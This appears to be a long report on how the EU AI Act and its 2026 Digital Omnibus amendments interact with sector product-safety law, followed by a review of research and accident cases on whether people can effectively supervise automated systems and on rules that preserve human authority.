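Specialists in each industry designed the barriers around reactors and the evidence EASA wants for a runway detector. A general AI law covers the technology wherever companies use it, so one product can fall under two sets of safety rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, handles this overlap by dividing products into two groups. Makers of products in the first group must meet the Act's requirements directly. For the second, the EU is supposed to add those requirements to the industry's own rules.

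The EU revised this arrangement before the main requirements took effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, postponed the most important dates, narrowed a key definition and moved industrial machinery from the first group to the second. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lists 27 July 2026 as the date of entry into force. Many guides to the Act still give the old dates.

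### How the Act divides products

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act determines when AI in a regulated product is "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 6* lists two conditions, and both must hold. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before sale.

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. How these apply depends on where the law covering the product appears in Annex I. The table condenses the amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*.

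| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices, diagnostic tests, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, recreational craft, cableways, gas appliances, radio equipment, protective equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Cars, motorcycles, farm vehicles, railways, marine equipment, aviation security, unmanned aircraft, machinery |
| Effect of the Act | Its requirements apply directly, alongside the product law | Its requirements reach the product only through the sector's own law |

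The laws in Section A set general safety requirements, and manufacturers show that they meet them, often by following European standards. The AI Act works the same way, so it fits with these laws fairly easily. Most laws in Section B have their own approval systems, such as type approval for cars. But machinery law is structured like the Section A laws, so its structure doesn't explain why it moved to Section B.

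Annex I contains no nuclear safety law. AI in a power station could still be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in electricity supply.

### Brain-scan software under Section A

Suppose the company with FDA-approved software for spotting bleeds in brain scans now wants to sell it in the EU. EU device law places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. The software is itself a medical device and requires this outside assessment, so it meets both conditions in article 6(1).

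The company first prepares the documents and systems any device maker needs, including a clinical evaluation, a risk management file, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It then adds material for the AI Act, such as evidence that its training and test scans represent the patients the software will serve, and a description of the logs the software keeps. The company can put everything in one technical file. A single notified body can check both sets of requirements through the device procedure, and the company signs one declaration of conformity.

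Any duplication is therefore in the content of the file more than in the number of approvals. For example, if the software misses more bleeds in older patients, a device assessor would treat this as a weakness in clinical performance, while under the AI Act it is also an issue of data quality and bias. The same test results may have to satisfy two differently worded requirements. The Act lets companies build its risk and quality checks into their existing systems. Device makers also don't have to report most incidents twice, because they report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act and report other incidents under device law.

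The Omnibus adds a way to remove some of the remaining overlap. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. This means comparing the Act with 11 product laws, requirement by requirement. Until the Commission finishes, the company can't know which parts of its file will be unnecessary.

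Notified bodies already designated under a Section A law may assess AI if they have shown certain competences. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, only about six months before the requirements for their customers' products begin.

### A cargo drone under Section B

Suppose a large cargo drone uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. It will fly over a city, and the risk is high enough that EASA has to certify the design. The network is a safety component, so the drone also appears to meet both conditions in article 6(1). But because EU aviation law is in Section B, almost none of the Act's requirements apply to the drone.

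EASA does the assessment, and no AI notified body is involved. The company agrees with EASA on the rules that apply to the design and on a plan for showing compliance, then submits its safety assessment, test reports and evidence about the network. If EASA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate. The company makes no separate AI declaration and faces little risk of duplicate paperwork, but there is a risk of a gap, because the Act's requirements on data or logging bind the company only once they appear in aviation rules.

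Annex I covers EU aviation law only where it concerns unmanned aircraft. A runway detector on an airliner is therefore outside the list, although new aviation rules may still apply the Act's requirements to it. *The Drone in the Room* (sUAS News, 2026), by a drone lawyer, describes frustration in a field that people assume is "covered by a law that, on close reading, barely mentions it".

Both routes can also apply to a single drone. If the police fitted the cargo drone with software that recognises faces in a crowd, that software would be high-risk under Annex III and would have to comply with the Act directly. Aviation law would still govern the network the drone uses to avoid other aircraft.

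### What article 108 asks of aviation

Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. It inserts much the same instruction in six places, which concern airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*). The instruction is that when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account".

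This instruction is fairly weak. It applies only when the Commission writes such rules, and it sets no deadline. It also does not require the Commission to copy the Act. Under the Omnibus recitals, the Commission should respect the technical features of aviation and not interfere with its existing system of assessment and enforcement. The Commission could probably adapt a requirement that suits aircraft badly, or even leave it out for good reasons, but it could not ignore the requirement.

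The Omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, extending it to aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. This changes the status of work that EASA had chosen to do, although the EU calls it a technical correction. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for its AI rulemaking, had listed aerodromes among the "other affected" areas that article 108 did not mention. The plan names 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, which suggests how much work the phrase "taken into account" can create.

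The European Commission's *Article 109* has the same wording for rules on the general safety of road vehicles. The requirement for machinery is much stronger. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. They must also reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, none of which article 108 covers. Factory robots and cargo drones are both in Section B, but only factory robots have a deadline for AI requirements.

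### Dates and definitions after the Omnibus

Most of the Act's high-risk provisions now start later than first planned.

| Provisions | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions to sector rule-makers, including article 108 | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

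The EU blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission also missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July. According to an October update to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

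Delays in standards especially affect manufacturers who may assess their own products if they follow European standards. The Omnibus confirms that they keep this option when they add AI. But they can use it only if they apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the option is unavailable until these exist.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". AI that only assists users, optimises performance or improves convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The turbine-maintenance software shows why that exception is needed. Similarly, a program that plans the cargo drone's route to save energy is still a safety component if an error could drain the battery over a crowded street.

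A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This exemption would give the maker of the brain-scan software a reason to launch early and put off improvements. The text is unclear on whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change.

Moving machinery was contentious. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreements over Annex I delayed it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the move was meant to avoid overlaps and inconsistent enforcement by giving priority to the sector's own rules. Medical device makers had wanted the same treatment. The Commission proposed it in December 2025 as part of a wider reform of device law, but the Omnibus left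 medical devices in Section A.

### Existing regulators in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. ONR, the nuclear regulator, has used mock safety cases for weld inspection to examine AI under nuclear law. Where existing law was inadequate, Parliament has sometimes written a new law for the sector. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

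Under this approach, a principle has no effect where no regulator has the power to apply it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated. This weakness matters less for aircraft and reactors, whose regulators have strong powers.

Some EU law also still applies in Northern Ireland under its post-Brexit arrangements. According to a memorandum from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), this includes the amendments to the machinery regulation, subject to scrutiny by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The EU's aviation regulation is not included, according to a document from the assembly. A factory robot sold in Belfast may therefore have to meet requirements that started out in the AI Act, while a drone sold there comes under British rules.

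In the United States, Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and NHTSA, the FAA, the FDA and the NRC each apply the laws they already had. The sharper dispute is between the federal government and the states. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and called for a proposed uniform federal framework that would override many of them. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, and it did not give the safety agencies common AI requirements.

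American robotaxis have no federal driving standard, but the lack of a general AI law is not the reason. A law on the EU model would not have directly supplied a standard, because cars fall under Section B of Annex I of the EU AI Act. Someone in the sector would still have had to decide how well the software must drive.

### The case for one law

The best argument for a general AI law is that it can cover products that sector rules miss because those rules follow the boundaries of old industries. For example, hospital software that decides which patients wait longest for routine surgery may not be a medical device, but it can still do serious harm.

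A related argument is that people should have equal protection across sectors. A supplier might sell the same vision network to makers of lifts, cars and drones. If each sector set its own standard for training data, people would have less protection with one machine than with another for no good reason, and the supplier would have to prove similar things three times.

A general AI law can also protect rights that safety regulators rarely consider. EASA can judge whether a drone will hit another aircraft, but it has less experience judging whether the drone's camera discriminates against people on the ground. The Omnibus recitals similarly justify the Act by describing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, which the Act addresses by supplementing product law without duplicating it.

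Consumer groups feared that simplification would weaken this protection. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, described the Commission's wider digital package of November 2025 as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. The European Parliament disagreed about the AI part, maintaining in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the changes help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

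### The case for sector control

Supporters of sector control argue that safety depends on details that only specialists know. A general requirement for "accuracy" means little for a runway detector until someone specifies the weather, the distance and the consequences of a miss. General wording can also be unsuitable for some machines. The Act's article on human oversight lists a stop button as one way to interrupt an AI system, which makes sense for a sorting machine but could make a drone crash.

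Sector regulators can already ground aircraft, recall cars and shut down plants, and they have inspectors and accident investigators. A new AI authority would need years to build the same capacity, as the slow start of the AI Act's institutions suggests.

Many manufacturers preferred sector regulation, or at least more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Philips, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The Omnibus gave makers of Annex I products a one-year delay. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted medical devices moved to Section B so that companies would face a single set of rules.

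*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That is a fair description of the changes for medical devices so far, since the same requirements apply a year later. It fits machinery less well, because although the requirements should offer similar protection, people who know machines will apply them through a single procedure.

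Both sides have a point, and the Section B approach could in theory satisfy both by combining common requirements with specialist assessors. It works only if the common requirements are written into sector law, so the difference between the instructions for machinery and aviation matters. It would be easier to trust that aviation law will include them if article 108 set a deadline, as the machinery instruction does.

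### What anyone knows about cost and safety

The best-known cost figures are forecasts. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify, or about 5% to 9% of its price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, objected that this total relied on costs for companies that had none of the required processes in place.

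That objection is important for safety-critical products. The maker of the brain-scan software already needs a quality management system under device law, so it should not count the full price of one as a cost of the AI Act. Its extra costs are more likely to come from new evidence about data, from specialist assessors and from waiting for standards, and the Commission's averages give little information about those costs.

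By 2026 EU lawmakers had concluded that the burden was "heavier than expected". Their evidence came largely from consultations. The European Commission listed a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with stakeholders and a panel of small businesses. Consultations are a good way to learn where companies are struggling, but companies that want lighter rules have a reason to stress their costs, and the people a safety rule would protect seldom know enough to reply.

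There is no direct evidence yet on whether the Act makes products safer, because its high-risk requirements have not applied to any product. The exemption for older models may eventually allow a comparison, since hospitals will be using devices from before and after August 2028 at the same time, though researchers would have to allow for the newer devices being better anyway. The Omnibus also lets member states authorise real-world tests that check AI in Section B products against the Act's requirements before sale. If the authorities publish the results, those tests could show whether checking against the requirements finds faults that existing sector approval would miss.

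## Whether people can supervise automated systems

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and IMO's code calls for the people in charge of an autonomous ship to be able and prepared to take over at any time. Reinterpreting existing rules often depends on human oversight too. A flag state that reads "helmsperson" to include an officer ashore relies on that officer to notice trouble and steer the ship out of it. Psychologists have been testing whether people can do this kind of job since the 1940s. Many of their findings are discouraging, although people have also rescued systems that were failing.

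### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the problem, mainly for industrial plants. Her argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

Supervising an automated system usually means watching it and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something unusual is already happening, but skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer do the work may be inexperienced again. She also reported a concern that the first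 supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult. Companies automate decisions because a computer can make them faster than a person and take more into account. For the same reasons, an operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

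Her paper is an argument based on earlier research and contains no new experiment. Other researchers have studied the mechanisms separately, and in recent years they have done so with AI.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on vigilance to find out why radar operators missed targets. He asked servicemen to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the second.

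Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She proposed leaving the monitoring to automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The men in Mackworth's experiment watched a blank dial for signals that came 24 times an hour. If a ship's boat detector made one dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours, an officer working four-hour watches would meet one about once every 250 watches. A real sea should hold the officer's attention better than a blank dial, but the mistakes would be thousands of times rarer than Mackworth's signals.

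The US National Transportation Safety Board noted, after reviewing research for its report on a fatal test drive, that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). A manufacturer that improves its software may therefore make the human supervisor less effective, though the two together can still be safer if the software improves enough.

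### Accepting a wrong answer

People can also look at the evidence and still accept a machine's mistake, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

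Experience helped but was far from a reliable defence. This matters for the British weld-inspection proposal, in which a radiographer would review films that an AI component had already sorted.

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or watch officers, about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Some feared that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves or never learn to judge traffic. Respondents tended to say that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. But the assistant always gave correct advice, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would catch a mistake.

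### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who is paying attention may still lack situational awareness. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) uses the term in a standard sense, to mean perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Situational awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

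In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's awareness of a situation. Students made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, which at its highest setting made the decisions itself. When the system failed, students who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked alone. They had taken in the basic facts about equally well but understood the situation less well.

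Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and found that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. These are also the moments when a remote operator has to understand the situation quickly.

### The ship that was 17 miles off course

Automated equipment often has several modes, and the same display can mean different things in each. In 1994 Nadine Sarter and David Woods published a study of 20 airline pilots flying a simulated Boeing 737. Most of the pilots' difficulties with the automation came from losing track of its current mode or not fully understanding how the modes worked, particularly in unusual situations when they had little time.

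The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows how long such confusion can last. In June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston with more than 1,500 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading but does not correct for wind and current. Small letters on the receiver's display indicated the change. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was injured.

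In its 1997 report, the NTSB attributed the grounding mainly to the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, and also criticised the company's training and the system's design. The officers did not check the system against a second, independent navigation receiver, which was working and would have revealed the error. When a buoy appeared on the radar roughly where the chief officer expected one, he wrongly assumed it was that buoy. The second officer later told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not.

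The officers therefore saw plenty of evidence but interpreted it to fit the position on the screen. In its report on the test drive, the NTSB later cited this grounding as an example of automation complacency, its term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that AI may erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

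*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 but switched it on only on certain days. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

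This was an observational study, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched more quickly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

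The examinations that did use AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, still below the rate before AI was introduced, although 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because regular exposure to AI had made the trial doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. If so, regulators who rely on similar trials would overestimate what AI adds.

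*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in the Polish study. Two other studies of colonoscopy found no lasting loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at one hospital in Japan over three years, half of them examined with AI, and found that detection without AI did not decline.

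*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before, during and after a period of AI use. Across 5,013 examinations, it counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
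| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from before AI to after it. But the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

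Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's help, without permanently losing the ability. Both teams cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on.

The Polish conditions are more relevant to supervision, because a ship's officer who takes over from failed software has been relying on it until that moment and has not had months without it to recover old habits. The evidence is good enough to justify checking operators' unaided performance, but it does not establish how much AI reduces skill or for how long.

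### The last six seconds in Tempe

Even a skilled and attentive person needs time to act. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control from an automated car when there was no emergency. This took them between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer when they had been reading.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the timing from the car's data and cameras and from braking tests.

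| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop the car before the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second |
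| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It identified the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

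The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes of the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference.

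Some commentators emphasised the software. Twelve days before the NTSB adopted its report, Streetsblog (2019) blamed flaws in Uber's program. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had told the NTSB its newer software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB's findings partly support this emphasis. The software could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions. But the NTSB expected failures in a test system and concentrated on the missing safeguards.

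The table also shows a flaw in the plan for supervision. By the time the software recognised an emergency, it was too late for a person to stop the car, so the operator was a useful safeguard only if she spotted the danger before the software did.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional software. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after a similar failure, killing 157.

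Boeing expected pilots to recognise the fault as runaway trim, a known problem with the motor that adjusts the tail, and to switch the motor off. It therefore left MCAS out of their training, according to FLYING. But the pilots faced several other alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alerts that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" of the Ethiopian aircraft.

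In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB was concerned that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind the design. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the agency's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Indonesian investigators went further, finding that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that they also called for a fail-safe design with redundancy. Other contributing factors included poor maintenance, manual flying and communication between the pilots.

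The crashes are strong evidence against assuming how people will respond without testing it. Boeing's safety assessment in effect counted the pilots as a layer of protection, but Boeing had not tested how they would respond with all the alarms sounding at once.

### When people save the system

The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the night before the crash, and that crew landed safely. Soon after the crash, Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew could cope and the next could not. Skill may not fully explain the difference, although the Indonesian investigators did criticise the second crew's performance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the first crew to disable MCAS.

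The first crew then left both the continuous stall warning and the procedure they had used out of the aircraft's log, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The next crew had to solve the same problem with one fewer person.

Pilots have saved other aircraft after flight computers put them in danger. In 2008, faulty sensor data caused the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the aircraft sharply down twice off Western Australia. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control and landed at a nearby airfield.

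Accident statistics seldom include such rescues. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of ship collisions, but those figures leave out the collisions that crews prevented, so they cannot show whether removing people would make ships safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people who adapt them to circumstances.

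A person can also do better with a machine than alone. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Researchers compared 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected centres that had received AI devices with 547 at 97 control centres. Adenoma detection rose with AI at every skill level. The study is much larger than the Polish one and is strong evidence for using the devices.

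However, such studies measure joint performance when the AI is mostly working. A high joint detection rate does not show how well a person performs when the AI fails, which a regulator needs to know if it relies on that person as a backup. The radiologists in the German experiment also did well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but did worse when they were wrong.

### From older automation to modern AI

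Laboratory studies can identify a mechanism, but their numbers do not apply directly to a ship or a reactor. The participants are often students, the sessions last hours, and failures are frequent. Professionals know their work better, but they may spend years with a system that rarely fails. The accident reports show the same mechanisms among trained people at work, though investigators study only cases that ended badly.

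The findings on vigilance and undue trust probably apply to modern AI at least as strongly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and older equipment often does, by stopping or sounding an alarm. When a neural network misses a fishing boat, the screen looks the same as it would if no boat were there. Fluent explanations could make a wrong answer even harder to doubt.

Mode confusion may take a different form with learned components. An officer supervising one needs to know whether current conditions resemble its training data, but the display won't show this unless the designer adds an indicator for it. Retraining can also change how the component behaves without changing its display, so an officer's experience with the old version may be misleading.

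Skill loss among remote ship officers is harder to predict from the colonoscopy studies, because an endoscopist using AI still handles the instrument and makes the decisions. An officer who only watches a ship steer itself gets less practice, so the loss could be greater.

The time people have to respond to a failure varies more by industry than by type of software. Bainbridge thought a person could manage a shutdown if the process could safely run for several minutes while they diagnosed the fault, but that failures within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. Many ships in open water allow those minutes, while a car in a city does not. But time helps only if somebody knows there is a problem, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the ship had lost its GPS signal in the roughly 33 hours before it ran aground.

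## Rules and measures that keep human authority usable

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the legal authority to change course but did not know they needed to. Authority is usable only if the person who holds it also has the information, time, skill and means to act. Older safety rules were mostly written on the assumption that the person in command had these, because that person was at the controls. Newer rules are meant to provide them, and experiments with ships' officers and pilots show how hard that can be.

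### Masters, pilots and reactor operators

Under SOLAS, no one, including a ship's owner or charterer, may prevent the master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for safety of life or the marine environment. IMO's safety management code requires each company to state in its procedures that the master has "overriding authority". A master who shelters from a storm may cost the owner several days' earnings, and these rules bar the owner from interfering.

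An American pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it, although the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

The NRC lets only licensed operators work a nuclear reactor's controls. Anyone using other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if it must do so immediately to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator has to approve the action first.

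A master on the bridge can look out of the window, feel the ship roll and question the helmsperson. If the master moves to an office ashore, or software takes over the watch, someone has to provide a substitute for each of these.

### Article 14 and the ships code

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

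The provision on trust is the weakest of these because knowing about automation bias doesn't remove it. In the German experiment, even long experience gave radiologists only limited protection. A company could display a warning about overreliance on every screen and change very little. Article 14 also sets no response times, since the right measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

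Under IMO's code for autonomous ships, the master may work from a remote operations centre, and several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any moment. The company's procedures must preserve the master's overriding authority. The people managing the ship need "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, and they should always be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could literally meet that last standard, because every takeover carries some risk.

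If crew or other persons are on board, the master should be there too. But if the Tern, the uncrewed cement carrier, picked up survivors from a sinking yacht, it would have persons on board and no master with them. A flag state would presumably accept the remote master in that case, but the text should make an exception.

### Responsibility without the means

Discussions of autonomous ships often centre on a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for what the software does. da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, is more concerned about a "capability gap", in which the law names a responsible person who lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to do the job. If the Tern's video reaches the master 20 seconds late, the master is still responsible for avoiding the yacht.

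The capability gap is hard to spot in the ship's documents because they name a qualified person for every function. The master also has little control over the gap because the company writes the procedures, suppliers design the displays and sensors, and a telecommunications firm carries the data.

da Luz argues that the gap could put a government in breach of the law of the sea. Under the UN convention, a flag state must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, and must require their masters to help people in danger. If the Tern's rescue equipment won't work from shore, appointing a well-qualified master does not fulfil that duty. The argument is persuasive, although da Luz offers it as a way of reading the code and not as a new legal test.

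### Information an officer can use

The ships code calls for accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and for indicators that let operators check what the software is doing. One situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable, and the alert should help the operator understand the consequences and choose a response.

Existing bridge alarms often fall short of this. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For their most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and an operator taking over an uncrewed ship has no junior officer to ask.

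Software can also explain its proposals. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that compare a proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. Their planner adds up penalties for each possible course, such as those for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and distance from the planned route, and chooses the course with the lowest total. The explanation shows the penalty that differs most in the proposal's favour. For example, the officer might read that the proposed turn would pass another ship at 900 m, while a smaller turn would pass it at 400 m.

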